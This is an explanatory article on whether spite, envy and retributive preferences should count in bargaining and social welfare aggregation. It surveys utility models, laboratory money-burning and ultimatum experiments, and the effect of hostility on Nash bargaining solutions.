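# Whether to count preferences for other people's losses in bargaining and aggregation

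## What it means to prefer another person's loss

Anna and Bruno have 100 units of money to divide. Bruno would rather take 45 and have Anna get 30, with the other 25 wasted, than split the money evenly. This would leave him 5 units poorer than an even split, and his only gain would be that Anna is 20 units poorer. Bruno has a hostile preference, which is a preference, held for its own sake, that some other person be worse off. The term covers spite, envy and the wish for revenge.

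Hostile preferences are a problem for any procedure that starts from what people want. Parties to a negotiation, societies choosing policies, and developers who want an AI system to serve many people all have to decide whether to count a wish like Bruno's in full, discount it, or remove it.

### Utility, welfare and the terms of a bargain

A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. The numbers need not measure happiness. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that if someone's choices among gambles meet a few consistency conditions, there is a utility function whose expected value those choices maximise. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that the theory does not specify which preferences are acceptable. Bruno can prefer waste at Anna's expense and still meet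 all the conditions.

A utility function might record a person's own welfare or their all-in preference. Own welfare (w) is how well the person's own life or payoff goes, leaving out what they want for others. All-in preference is everything the person prefers, including what they want to happen to others. In *Games of Love and Hate*, Ray and Vohra (2020) find a version of this distinction in the work of the economist Paul Samuelson, who gave each person a "first-level" utility that depends only on their own consumption and a "second-level" utility that depends on everybody's first-level utilities. They also report a formula in which each person's preference is a weighted sum of everyone's interests. In this formula, Bruno's weight on Anna's interests is negative.

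The Pareto principle ranks one outcome above another if everyone prefers it. If we count only each person's own welfare, the even split ranks higher, because Anna and Bruno are both better off with 50 each than with 45 and 30. If we count all-in preferences, the principle no longer ranks the two outcomes, because Bruno prefers the wasteful one and Anna does not.

The disagreement point in a bargain is what each party gets if they fail to agree. Radulović and Mojašević (2021), in *Spite and Strong Reciprocity in the Bargaining Game*, asked Serbian law students to imagine owning a used textbook jointly with another student, who offers to buy them out for 1,000 dinars. If they refuse, the two owners sell the book to a third party, and in one version of the story each gets only 800 dinars. That 800 dinars each is the disagreement point, so a student who refuses in that version gives up 200 dinars.

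A social welfare function takes everybody's utilities and returns a ranking of outcomes for the group. The best-known form is a weighted sum. Weymark (2013), in *Harsanyi, John C. (1920–2000)*, states John Harsanyi's theorem supporting this form. If individuals and society all satisfy the expected-utility conditions, and society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is, then society must rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities. These conditions leave open whether the utilities should record all-in preference or own welfare. Bruno's hostility enters the sum only if they record all-in preference.

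### The hostility weight

The simplest model of a hostile preference needs one number. Write b for Bruno's payoff and a for Anna's. Then

Bruno's utility = b − h × a

where h, the hostility weight, is how much of his own payoff he would give up to lower hers by one unit.

At h = 0, Bruno is indifferent to what Anna gets. At h = 0.5, he will give up as much as one unit to take two from her. The even split is then worth 50 − 25 = 25 to him and the wasteful outcome 45 − 15 = 30, so he prefers the wasteful outcome. At h = 1, he will give up as much as one unit to take one from her. He cares only about how much more he gets than she does, so 20 for himself and nothing for Anna is as good as 60 and 40. If Anna also has h = 1, whatever raises his utility lowers hers by the same amount, so they never both prefer one agreement to another.

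Suppose Anna and Bruno must split the whole 100 and can't waste any of it or walk away. With h = 0.5, Bruno's utility is b − 0.5 × (100 − b), or 1.5b − 50. This rises with b, so he ranks the possible splits as a selfish man would. His hostility affects his choices only when somebody can destroy something or the talks can fail.

Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, used the same linear form with the opposite sign, so a positive coefficient marks an altruist and a negative one a spiteful player. He kept the coefficient between −1 and 1, so nobody cares more about an opponent's money than about their own. He cautioned that the linear form is an approximation for small sums and would be unsuitable for large stakes. He also cautioned that the coefficient depends on the units, so it is meaningful only if both people's payoffs are on a common scale. Putting payoffs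 on a common scale is much harder with welfare than with money.

A fixed coefficient turned out not to fit his data. In an ultimatum game one player proposes a division and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Levine worked out how spiteful responders would have to be to refuse as often as they did. But proposers come from the same population, and proposers with that much spite among them should have demanded a good deal more than they actually demanded. So he let the weight depend on the opponent. In terms of h, a player's working weight becomes

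(own h + r × opponent's h) / (1 + r)

where r, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly people respond to the sort of person they believe they face. (Levine's letter for r is λ, which has a different meaning below.) If Bruno has h = 0, believes that Anna has h = 0.5, and r = 1, he treats her with a weight of 0.25. He bears no standing ill will, yet he will pay to hurt someone he takes to be spiteful.

### Spite, envy, retribution, rivalry and threats

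That last case shows that Bruno's reasons for wanting Anna's share to shrink matter as well as the size of h. He might have any of several reasons, and the people who design a procedure may want to treat them differently.

A person's preference for another's loss is spiteful if it does not depend on the other being ahead or having done wrong. It is envious if it applies only while the other has more. For example, an envious person with 30 would give up some of it to reduce the other's 70, but would give up nothing if each had 50. The preference is retributive if it applies because the person thinks the other has done wrong.

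Rivalry and threats can look like a preference for another person's loss. If Bruno and Anna are the last two candidates for one job, he wants her to fail only because he would then get it. If there were a second job, he would no longer want her to fail. In a negotiation, he might announce that he will refuse any share below 60 and leave both of them with nothing, hoping that she gives in and he never has to do it. If he wants only the larger share, his h is zero. Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extended his original account of bargaining to cover such threats.

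We can tell these motives apart by asking whether Bruno would still want Anna to lose if the circumstances changed. In the table, "gain" means a gain to Bruno's own payoff, now or later, not the satisfaction of seeing her lose.

| Bruno's motive | Would he still want Anna's loss if it brought him no gain? | If she had less than he does? | If she had done no wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spite | Yes | Yes | Yes |
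| Envy | Yes | No | Yes |
| Retributive preference | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rivalry for a single prize | No | Yes, while she could still win it | Yes |
| Threat made for gain | No | Yes, while it could still move her | Yes |

Only spite, envy and the desire for retribution are hostile preferences. Rivals and people who make threats want something else, and would take it without the harm if they could.

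The literature does not use these terms consistently. In *Why Social Preferences Matter* (2002), Fehr and Fischbacher group together "spiteful or envious" people, who value another person's payoff negatively whatever the distribution and however that person has behaved. In the terms above, that is spite alone. Their concept of reciprocity includes the retributive case, since a reciprocal person answers a hostile act with a hostile act even when no material benefit can follow. *Spite and Development*, a study of experiments in northern India, defines spiteful preferences as the desire to reduce another's payoff merely to raise one's own relative payoff. In the terms above, that desire is spite if it persists once the person is ahead, and envy if it does not. If Bruno's aim is a prize that goes to whoever is ahead, his preference is rivalry.

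The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Envy* distinguishes benign envy, in which a person wants what a rival has, from invidious envy, in which the person also wants the rival to lose it. Some philosophers deny that the benign form is envy at all. The dispute matters little for bargaining and aggregation, because wanting what a rival has, without wanting the rival to lose it, is not a hostile preference. The person the entry calls a "decent envier" is a harder case, because they have a hostile preference that never shows in what they do. They have some desire that the rival lose out but would not push a secret button to make it happen, perhaps because they like the rival or because it would be a rotten thing to do.

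It is also hard to tell envy from retribution by asking people why they want someone else to lose. Resentment, unlike envy as such, involves a moral complaint, but envious people tend to find one to justify the feeling, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Someone who says that a richer neighbour cheated may be giving the cause of their hostility or an excuse for it.

We can infer even less from behaviour alone. Radulović and Mojašević distinguish spiteful behaviour, in which people harm themselves for no net reward, from spite as a preference, since a sense of unfairness or a dislike of unequal outcomes can produce the same behaviour. People may also refuse an offer because they expect to gain later. Fehr and Fischbacher describe an experiment in which people played ten ultimatum games, each against a new opponent. Proposers knew how the responder had behaved before in one condition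 but not in the other. When the record is visible, refusing a low offer builds a reputation for toughness and leads to better offers later, so even a responder with h = 0 has reason to refuse. When the record is hidden, that reason disappears, and a refusal is much better evidence of hostility.

### Wanting her to have less, or wanting her thwarted

So far Bruno has wanted Anna's payoff to be low. He might instead want her preferences frustrated, whatever they are. If Anna wants only money for herself, the two wishes are the same.

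It is also nearly the same if she is hostile in return. Let her weight on Bruno's utility be k, and let each of them now dislike the other's utility instead of the other's payoff. Bruno's utility is then b − h × (Anna's utility), and hers is a − k × (Bruno's utility). Substituting one into the other gives

Bruno's utility = (b − h × a) / (1 − h × k)

As long as h × k is below 1, this ranks outcomes just as the simple model did. Above 1, the sign flips and Bruno's utility falls as his own money rises, which doesn't plausibly describe anybody. Ray and Vohra discuss the same problem among people who love each other too much. When each gives double weight to the other's utility, the only solution makes both happier as their consumption falls, which Ray and Vohra call absurd.

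Wanting Anna to be poorer and wanting her to be thwarted can lead Bruno to act differently when she cares about something other than money. Suppose she wants a wood that she will never visit to be left standing. Felling it would not make her poorer, so Bruno has no interest in felling it if he wants her poorer, but he would pay to have it felled if he wants her thwarted. Or suppose she wants to give her whole share to a hospital. Bruno will gladly let her if he wants her poorer, but he will try to stop her if he wants her thwarted.

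Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023), written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, calls an agent spiteful if, "at least under some conditions", it has an intrinsic motivation to frustrate other agents' preferences. This wider target suits AI systems, which might have goals without having lives that go well or badly. Because the motivation need only be present under some conditions, their term is also broader than "spite" as used here. It includes vengefulness, which here counts as retributive preference, and hostility towards particular groups, which here counts as spite unless the person blames the group for some wrong. Their "spite" is therefore closer to hostile preference as a whole. Like the definitions above, it excludes punishment that an agent carries out only for what the punishment will achieve.

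### Predicting people and deciding what to do

Whether a model of behaviour should include hostile preferences is an empirical matter. Fehr and Fischbacher argue that economists go wrong on core questions when they leave out preferences about other people's payoffs. A model with purely selfish responders implies that they accept any positive offer in an ultimatum game, yet across hundreds of experiments responders refused offers of less than a fifth of the money between 40 and 60 per cent of the time. Fehr and Fischbacher grant that some people are spiteful, but drop spite from the rest of their analysis because reciprocity seems to explain more of people's punishing behaviour.

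None of this bears on whether a decision procedure should give hostile preferences any weight. An arbitrator dividing the 100 units may think that Bruno's wish to see Anna poorer deserves no weight. But if Bruno can reject the result, the arbitrator still needs to know how strong that wish is.

The possible treatments can go into a single formula. Let the discount λ be the share of a hostile preference that a procedure allows to count, and let the procedure replace Bruno's utility with

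b − λ × h × a

Setting λ = 1 counts the preference in full, so the procedure uses his all-in preference. Setting λ = 0 removes it, so the procedure counts only his own welfare, b. He still keeps his full claim to his own share. Values in between discount the preference. With h = 0.5, the even split and the wasteful outcome score as follows.

| Treatment | Bruno 50, Anna 50 | Bruno 45, Anna 30 |
|---|---|---|
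| Count in full (λ = 1) | 25 | 30 |
| Discount by half (λ = 0.5) | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| Remove (λ = 0) | 50 | 45 |

If Bruno's preference for the other person's loss is counted in full, his input favours the waste. If that preference is removed, his input favours avoiding the waste, and if it is discounted by half, his input is equal for both outcomes. Bruno's feelings are the same in every row.

A procedure could also set λ separately for each motive, for example removing spite while counting retributive preferences in full. These treatments need different amounts of information. Counting Bruno's preferences in full requires only his overall ranking of outcomes. Any λ below 1 also requires an estimate of how much of that ranking comes from hostility, which could not be inferred from his choices among simple splits of the 100. Varying λ by motive further requires information about why he wants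 Anna to lose.

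## What experiments show about how common such preferences are

Most of the evidence about hostile preferences comes from laboratory games in which strangers play for small sums of money. Researchers can easily run these games and count the hostile acts, but identifying the motives is much harder, because spite, envy and the wish for retribution often lead to the same act.

### Why a refusal does not reveal its motive

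Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze published the pioneering ultimatum experiment in 1982, and economists have repeated it many times since. Levine used data from sessions that Alvin Roth and colleagues ran in four countries, mostly with about $10 to divide. Participants played ten rounds, each with a new opponent. Levine kept only the 130 offers from the last round, because people had had time to learn the game by then.

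| Proposer's demand, out of $10 | Number of offers | Share that responders accepted |
|---|---|---|
| About $5 | 37 | 100% |
| About $6 | 67 | 82% |
| $6.75 or more | 26 | 65% |

Nobody refused a roughly even split, but about a third of responders refused when the proposer left them $3.25 or less.

Suppose Anna proposes to keep 80 of the 100 units and give Bruno 20. If he refuses, both get nothing. A spiteful Bruno gets a utility of 20 − 80h from accepting, so he refuses when h exceeds 0.25, because his utility from accepting is then negative.

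An envious Bruno might refuse too. The usual model of envy comes from Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, who proposed in 1999 that people dislike unequal payoffs, and dislike them more when they are the ones behind. For two people, the formula that Schwaninger (2021), in *Sharing with the Powerless Third*, gives for their model comes down to this:

If behind: utility = own payoff − α × (other's payoff − own payoff)

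If ahead: utility = own payoff − β × (own payoff − other's payoff)

Here α is the envy weight and β is the weight on being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume β is at least 0, below 1, and no larger than α. Bruno would be 60 units behind Anna, so accepting is worth 20 − 60α to him, and he refuses if α exceeds one third. Since β is never negative, nobody in this model would give up any of their own payoff to harm someone who has no more than they do.

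Or Bruno might want to punish Anna because he thinks she has treated him badly. He then refuses if punishing her is worth more to him than 20 units. How much it is worth depends on how badly he thinks she has behaved, so no single threshold applies.

The size of the offer shows how strong each motive would have to be if it acted alone, but it doesn't settle the question.

| Offer to Bruno, out of 100 | He refuses from spite if h is above | He refuses from envy if α is above |
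|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 30 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| 40 | 0.67 | 2 |
| 50 | 1 | No envy weight is high enough |

In Roth's sessions, 18 per cent of the responders who would have got about $4 refused it. If spite alone moved them, they were willing to give up 67 cents for each dollar they took from a stranger. People that spiteful should also destroy a stranger's money whenever they can do it for free. The later experiments below suggest that a smaller share of people do this, so most refusals probably come from envy or retribution.

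Counting refusals in ultimatum games across many studies would do little to show how common such preferences are, because the number of refusals depends on what proposers expect as well as on what responders want. Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo (2022), in *Experimental Insights on Anti-Social Behavior*, combined 93 studies of people who destroy others' earnings for no financial gain. They left out ultimatum games, partly because proposers usually offer enough to avoid a refusal.

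### Taking the motives apart

Experimenters can separate the motives by changing who is ahead and how they got there. In each situation below, one person can pay to reduce another's payoff, and the table lists the motives that would lead them to do it.

| Situation | Spite | Envy | Retributive preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other has more, and chose the unequal division | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The other has more, but a computer chose the division | Yes | Yes | No |
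| The other has the same or less, and has done nothing | Yes | No | No |
| The other has less, but has behaved badly | Yes | No | Yes |

Johnson, Dawes and colleagues (2009) put people in anonymous groups of four, and a computer gave each member a random sum. Everyone could see the others' sums and reduce them. Because the sums were random, nobody in the group was to blame for them. *Egalitarian motives in humans* (2007) reports that people in a game designed to isolate such motives paid to cut others' incomes, and that the amount of inequality strongly affected how often they did so and by how much.

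People in the same experiment also paid to raise others' incomes, so what looks like envy may be a concern for equality. Someone who wants to lower the top incomes and raise the bottom ones for that reason would accept Anna's loss as a means to a more equal result, and wouldn't have a hostile preference in the sense used here. Johnson and colleagues also found that people with stronger preferences for equality were more willing to punish free-riders, who take from a common pot without paying in. Some of what looks like retribution in those games may therefore be a dislike of inequality.

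Loewenstein, Thompson and Bazerman (1989), in *Social utility and decision making in interpersonal contexts*, studied how people in a dispute value the other side's payoff compared with their own. The typical person's utility rose steeply as they caught up with the other side, then fell slightly as they pulled ahead. The researchers varied whether the dispute was personal or about business, and whether the two sides had a good, neutral or bad relationship. Both strongly affected how people felt about being ahead, but not how they felt about being behind.

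Money-burning experiments go further by letting participants destroy each other's money. Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others’ Incomes?*, recruited 116 people at Warwick University, most of them students, and put them in groups of four. Participants first won or lost money by betting. The two in each group whose surnames came first in the alphabet also received extra money, which everyone could see on their screens. After this, the favoured players had about £11 on average and the others about £6. Each player could then pay to destroy the others' money, at a price of between 2 and 25 pence per pound, and kept none of what they destroyed.

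Nearly two thirds of the players (62.5 per cent) burned some of the other players' money, and the average player lost almost half of their earnings. Richer players lost more. But players without the advantage burned gifts much more than winnings from bets. Envy alone can't explain this, because a purely envious person wouldn't care how another player got the money. It isn't clearly retribution either, because the favoured players hadn't done anything and it was the experimenters who had favoured them. Zizzo and Oswald attribute the difference to whether the money was deserved, which none of the models they tested could represent.

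The favoured players did roughly the opposite, targeting betting winnings more than gifts. About 15 per cent of the burners among them burned the poorer players' money at least as heavily as the other favoured player's. Envy hardly explains this. Zizzo and Oswald think these players expected the poorer ones to do the same to them and retaliated in advance, which was possible because everybody chose at the same time.

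In *Money Burning and Stealing in the Laboratory*, Zizzo (2000) ran a version in which only one randomly chosen person's decisions took effect. This removes any reason to burn other people's money pre-emptively, because if your decision counts, nobody else's does. Zizzo and Oswald describe the results as broadly consistent with theirs. Across Zizzo's experiments, 80 per cent of the people who burned or redistributed money took at least as much from the richest player as from the next richest, and so on down. So people still do a good deal of burning when they have no reason to fear that others will burn their money, and they mainly target richer players.

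### Destroying the money of someone who is not ahead

In *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, Abbink and Sadrieh (2008) tried to remove both inequality and wrongdoing as motives for harming someone else. Forty students at Tilburg University worked in fixed anonymous pairs and earned money by filling in questionnaires about magazine advertisements. The number of advertisements varied at random, so both partners had the same expected earnings. After each round, each student could destroy up to 80 cents of their partner's earnings, which neither cost nor earned them any money.

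Students in the experiment could destroy a partner's money. When the partner could see exactly what had happened, 8.5 per cent of decisions were destructive. When a random draw also destroyed some of the money, so that the partner usually couldn't tell who was responsible, the figure was 39.4 per cent. Students who had earned little in a round did not destroy noticeably more than the rest, which is evidence against envy as the motive. When the damage was hidden, students who had just suffered heavy losses didn't destroy more either, which is evidence against revenge.

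The 39.4 per cent is a share of decisions, not of people. The same pairs made these decisions over eight rounds, and the whole experiment had only 40 participants. Abbink and Sadrieh attribute the destruction to a pleasure in being nasty, but they acknowledge that it might also be what they call pre-emptive retaliation, where a student with no ill will destroys the partner's money because they expect the partner to destroy theirs.

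Later work suggests that such destruction is common. In *The moral costs of nastiness* (2009), Klaus Abbink and Benedikt Herrmann had people play once and pay for any damage they did. Jeon and Mago (2026), in *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making*, a review of these games, report that players paid one unit for every five they destroyed. They also report that 25.8 per cent of participants destroyed money when the loss could have been due to chance, against 10 per cent when it could not. Of those who destroyed money when chance could have been responsible, 56.3 per cent expected the other player to do the same to them. So about 11 per cent of all participants in that version paid to destroy a stranger's money without expecting the stranger to destroy theirs.

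A better way to remove the fear is to let only one of the two players do any damage. Jeon and Mago collect four experiments of this kind, and the results don't agree:

| Experiment | Share who did damage when only they could |
|---|---|
| Abbink and de Haan (2014) | 0% |
| Simunovic and colleagues (2013) | 4% |
| Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) | 11.5% |
| Kessler and colleagues (2012) | 15.5% |

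In Abbink and de Haan's game, a player could pay to wipe out the other's earnings and leave them unable to hit back. The rate of destruction was zero when only one player had this option and 77.8 per cent when both did. In Simunovic and colleagues' simpler version, it rose from 4 per cent to about half. Most of those who had struck first chose a shield instead when offered one, which suggests they had acted out of fear rather than spite.

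Differences in price may explain some of the gap between the four results. Striking cost money in Abbink and de Haan's game, while Chowdhury and colleagues let more than 400 Americans reduce a stranger's income online for free. Even so, nearly nine in ten of the Americans chose not to.

Punishing people who cooperate can also look like pure spite. In a public goods game, players decide how much to pay into a common pot that benefits everyone, and in some versions they can then pay to fine each other. Players usually fine those who paid in little, but some fine the generous ones. In 2008, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter found that this was far more common in some cities than in others. It is weak evidence of spite, because a player who paid in little may be taking revenge on the people most likely to have fined them. Karakostas and colleagues looked at related games, in which players can answer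 one punishment with another, and found damage in 14 per cent of decisions, the lowest rate of any type of game they covered. They left out games with a single round of punishment because they could not separate hostile punishment in those games from the kind that supports cooperation.

### Small stakes, boredom and experimenter demand

Someone might burn a few pounds out of curiosity but never a month's wages, and the experiments only partly address this possibility. Zizzo and Oswald had expected a price of 25 pence per pound to stop nearly all the burning. People burned less at that price, but the share who burned did not clearly fall, and players spent an average of 14.6 per cent of their own earnings on burning. Zizzo and Oswald also point to ultimatum games with larger pots, where responders still refused offers of less than 30 per cent in the final round. Masclet and Rebière (2023),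 as described by Jeon and Mago, found that using real instead of hypothetical money slightly reduced the amount of destruction without changing its pattern. These results make it unlikely that the behaviour would vanish as soon as it cost something, but they are weak evidence about disputes over a house or a company.

The objection that people destroy money out of boredom looks weaker. Abbink and Sadrieh placed the destruction decision inside a long and tedious task, so participants had something to do other than burn money. Destruction was also far more common when it was hidden, and bored people would have no reason to care who was watching. It also rose sharply in the last round, when the partner could no longer retaliate.

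Some participants may destroy money because they think the researcher wants them to, a problem called experimenter demand. Zizzo and Oswald used the neutral word "eliminate" and never suggested that anyone should do it. In some sessions they also added a spoken explanation stressing that nobody could gain by destroying others' money. Among participants who had understood the experiment, 67 per cent burned others' money without this explanation and 58 per cent did so with it, although the average amount burned was higher with it. Direct pressure may matter more. Karakostas and colleagues found that people did damage in 41 per cent of decisions in seven treatments where an authority pressed them to, compared with 30 per cent in other treatments, though seven treatments are too few to be sure of the difference.

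Another problem with the simplest of these games is that participants can affect the other person only by harming them, so every slip, misunderstanding or idle experiment counts as hostility and no opposite errors cancel it out. This noise might account for most of a 4 per cent rate of harm, but probably not most of a 15 per cent rate. It also would not explain why people single out the rich, or do more damage when they can hide it.

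Karakostas and colleagues also checked for distortions across the literature. Published studies did not in general report more destruction than unpublished ones, and it made no difference whether people had earned the money or received it from the experimenter. Asking people to say in advance what they would do in every possible case did inflate the figures. Field experiments found more destruction than laboratory ones, so the laboratory's artificial setting does not seem to produce the behaviour.

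### Opponents people know something about

Outside the laboratory, people seldom deal with completely anonymous strangers, and experiments suggest that knowing even one fact about the other person can affect how much damage people do. When Chowdhury and colleagues told participants the other person's politics, both Democrats and Republicans did more damage, though Democrats responded especially strongly and Republicans responded only when they didn't know the other person's income. Mill and Morgan (2022), also covered in Jeon and Mago's review, found that Clinton voters were more spiteful towards Trump supporters than towards others, while Trump voters were more spiteful in general but did not discriminate by party. These designs do not distinguish spite towards a group from retribution for what the group has supposedly done.

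How often people destroy money also depends on whether they decide alone or in a group. Bauer and colleagues (2024) gave money-destroying tasks to more than 10,000 people, including students, adolescents and nationally representative samples of adults. According to Jeon and Mago, the rate of destruction rose from about 4 per cent when people decided alone to 13 per cent when they decided as part of a group and nobody could tell who was responsible. It fell again when the group had to discuss and justify its choice. The samples are the best in this literature, and the 4 per cent rate is well below what most student experiments have found.

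There is less evidence from actual negotiation. Mislin, Boumgarden and colleagues (2015), in *Accounting for reciprocity in negotiation and social exchange*, measured people's emotions towards their counterparts in laboratory negotiations, and argue that people come away from good and bad exchanges wanting to repay them. Such wishes would be retributive preferences or gratitude, not spite. Schwaninger let two people negotiate freely over how to divide money between themselves and a powerless third person. When they gave the third person anything, the two negotiators kept equal amounts in 94 per cent of cases. Hardly anyone would help the third person if it meant getting less than the other negotiator. So a dislike of getting less than others can shape an agreement even when nobody wishes anyone harm.

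Spite is hard to measure in divorce and litigation, even though they are obvious places to look for it. A husband who spends more on lawyers than the disputed furniture is worth may want his wife to suffer, but he may also overrate his chances in court, be punishing a real betrayal, or want to look tough before the argument about the children. Court files record what a dispute cost and who refused which offer, but as in the ultimatum game, a refusal can have more than one motive. Court cases involve more possible motives than the game does, and researchers can't rerun them without the grievance.

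### How common and how strong

The broadest estimate, from Karakostas and colleagues, covers 93 studies of 22,200 people in 38 countries. On average, people reduced someone else's earnings in 30 per cent of the decisions where they could, and destroyed about 20 per cent of the maximum possible. The 30 per cent is a share of decisions, and it combines damage done from fear, revenge, envy and spite, so it doesn't show how many people have hostile preferences. It is also an average over very different games. In vendetta games, where players take turns to steal from each other at a cost, damage occurred in 60 per cent of decisions. Across all types of game, rates in individual treatments ranged from 1 to 88 per cent.

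In their treatments where luck had put the chooser ahead, people still did damage in 19 per cent of decisions, compared with 26 per cent where luck had put them behind. The 19 per cent figure is more direct evidence of spite, because envy cannot explain damage by someone who is ahead. But the poorer player could also attack in many of these games, so some of the damage may have been done out of fear, and 19 per cent is probably too high an estimate of spite.

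Levine's estimate is the most explicit and the most dependent on its assumptions. He assumed three types of people and matched them to the three levels of demand in Roth's data. He classed the 20 per cent who demanded most as spiteful, the middle 52 per cent as mildly spiteful, and the 28 per cent who asked for about half as altruists. So the claim that a fifth of people are spiteful depends on attributing the largest demands to spite, though a merely greedy person who expected the responder to give in would have made the same demand. His preferred parameter values are h = 0.9 for the spiteful type and h = 0.22 for the middle type.

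He then tested these numbers on a different game, in which two players take turns either to grab most of a growing pot or to pass. He calculated that players lost about 1.5 cents each per game by departing from their best choice if his three types are assumed, compared with 14.5 cents if everyone is assumed to be selfish. That is a success, although he had used the last move of the same game to estimate how altruistic the altruists were.

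The estimates do badly on a harder test, the money-destroying games. Under Levine's formula, which adjusts a person's weight for the opponent they expect to face, the spiteful type would give up about 69 cents to take a dollar from an average stranger, and the middle type about 22 cents. Together these types make up 72 per cent of the population, and all of them should destroy a stranger's money if it costs nothing. In Chowdhury and colleagues' experiment, where destroying money was free, 11.5 per cent of people did so. Other estimates were too low. Zizzo and Oswald calculated that at most 7 per cent of people would burn money in their experiment under one published distribution of types, and at most 34.5 per cent under another. The actual share was 62.5 per cent.

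The most likely reason for Levine's overestimate is that his model uses one hostility weight for all situations. A responder who gets a low offer would always end up with less than the proposer, who is also the person responsible for the gap, so his data could not distinguish spite from envy. The model allows for some retribution, because people respond to the type of person they think they are facing, but apparently not enough. People may also find it easier to refuse an offer than to attack someone who has left them alone.

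Everyday markets are also unlikely to reveal these preferences. Levine showed that when nine buyers bid for one object, spiteful buyers can behave exactly like selfish ones. A buyer who drops out to hurt the seller doesn't stop the sale, because another buyer takes the object. Spite shows when one person can block or destroy what another would get, as in a negotiation between two parties.

The best evidence on spite in the strict sense comes from experiments in which the chooser has nothing to gain, nothing to fear and no reason for complaint. Between none and about 15 per cent of people harm someone else in these experiments, and about a tenth is a reasonable guess for anonymous strangers playing for small sums. Hostility towards people who are ahead, or who seem to have behaved badly, is clearly more common, but nobody has a comparable figure for it, because much of it may be a concern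 for equality or fairness. These rates also don't identify a fixed minority of spiteful people. Abbink and Sadrieh leave open whether the people who destroyed money in their game are the same people who cooperate in others.

The strength of these preferences is even less certain than how common they are. Someone who pays one unit to destroy five has a hostility weight of at least 0.2 at that moment, which is enough to matter in a bargain. But people with a fixed weight would destroy everything they could when destruction was free, and in Abbink and Sadrieh's hidden version those who destroyed anything destroyed only about half of the maximum on average. A fixed weight should also make people stop destroying one by one as the price rises, which did not clearly happen at Warwick. Measuring Bruno's h in one game would therefore give little reason to trust that value in a negotiation with different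 stakes, a different opponent, or a different chance of being found out.

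## How a preference for the other side's loss changes a bargain

Bruno's hostility toward Anna affects how they divide things when either can refuse a deal. If they fail to agree, Bruno loses his share, but Anna also loses hers, which he counts as partial compensation. He is therefore willing to refuse offers that a selfish man would take.

### Nash's solution when one side is hostile

Nash's bargaining solution, published in 1950, picks the agreement that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point. Nash showed that only this rule meets four conditions. The parties never settle on one agreement when both would prefer another. Parties in identical positions get equal gains. Changing the units in which we measure one party's utility does not change the agreement. Removing agreements that the parties would not have chosen anyway does not change it either. None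 of these conditions restricts what the parties may want, so the rule counts Bruno's hostility like any other preference.

Suppose they have 1 unit to divide and both get nothing if they fail to agree. Bruno gets b and Anna gets 1 − b. Anna cares only about her own share, so her gain is 1 − b. Bruno's utility is

b − h × (1 − b) = (1 + h) × b − h

If the talks fail, his utility is zero. He therefore refuses any share that would give him a negative utility, which means any share below h/(1 + h). The Nash solution maximises

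[(1 + h) × b − h] × (1 − b)

This product is zero when Bruno gets exactly his minimum and zero again when he gets everything. It peaks halfway between the two, at

b = (1 + 2h) / (2 × (1 + h))

| Bruno's hostility weight (h) | Smallest share he accepts | Share he receives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

With h = 0.5, Bruno will not accept less than a third, and he receives two thirds. He gets more money than a selfish man would in his position, and the extra comes entirely from Anna's share. He doesn't need to bluff, because he would prefer a breakdown to a share of 0.3. They also divide the whole sum. Although Bruno prefers 45 for himself and 30 for Anna to an even split of 100, he likes 67 for himself and 33 for Anna better still.

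Bolle and Otto, in *Role-dependent Social Preferences*, derive the same minimum share and extend it to cases where the parties have something to fall back on. Rearranging their formula gives Bruno's minimum as his own fallback plus h/(1 + h) times what a breakdown would destroy. Say that without a deal he would get 0.2 and Anna 0.4, so that a breakdown destroys 0.4. With h = 0.5, his minimum rises from 0.20 to 0.33, and his share under the Nash solution rises from 0.40 to about 0.47. The same hostility gained him 0.17 when neither had a fallback. His willingness to cause a breakdown gains him less here because Anna has less to lose from one.

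If both sides would get nothing without a deal, envy doesn't change the Nash solution. However strong Bruno's envy, he gets exactly half, as he would if he were selfish. With envy weight α, he refuses any share below α/(1 + 2α), but this is always less than half, and he stops being envious once he has half.

A retributive preference has the same effect as spite as long as Bruno thinks Anna has wronged him, so an apology can be worth money to her. If the apology lowered his h from 0.5 to 0.25, her share would rise from a third to two fifths.

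### When both sides are hostile

If Anna is hostile too, with the same weight h, she also refuses any share below h/(1 + h), so Bruno can get at most 1/(1 + h). Both would then accept any split that gives Bruno between h/(1 + h) and 1/(1 + h). At h = 0.5 this range is a third to two thirds. At h = 0.8 it is only 0.44 to 0.56, and at h = 1 it shrinks to the even split, which neither prefers to no deal. If h is above 1, no split is acceptable to both.

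The Nash solution is an even split throughout, since their positions are identical. Their hostility gains neither of them any money and makes it easier for the talks to fail.

If their weights differ, a deal is possible as long as the product of the two weights is at most 1. So a very hostile person can still reach a deal with a mildly hostile one. If Bruno's weight is 2 and Anna's is 0.4, they can agree on any share for him between 0.67 and 0.71. Fallback payments change where this range lies, but not the condition for a deal.

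Bolle and Otto used weights of this kind to explain bargaining experiments that Ken Binmore and colleagues published in 1991. They needed weights between 0.7 and 1.2 for the side with the worse fallback and between 0.2 and 0.7 for the side with the better one. No single set of weights for both sides fitted the results. They argue that people take on different preferences in different bargaining roles, which is another reason to doubt that a person has the same hostility weight in every situation. They also chose their ranges knowing the results. When they applied the ranges to a second set of experiments, their predictions differed from the selfish prediction in the right direction, but by too much.

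### What an arbitrator can and cannot remove

Suppose an arbitrator sets the discount λ to zero and proposes an even split. Bruno is still hostile when he decides whether to sign. Half the unit gives him a utility of 0.5 − 0.5h, and he accepts if this is at least zero, that is, if h is at most 1.

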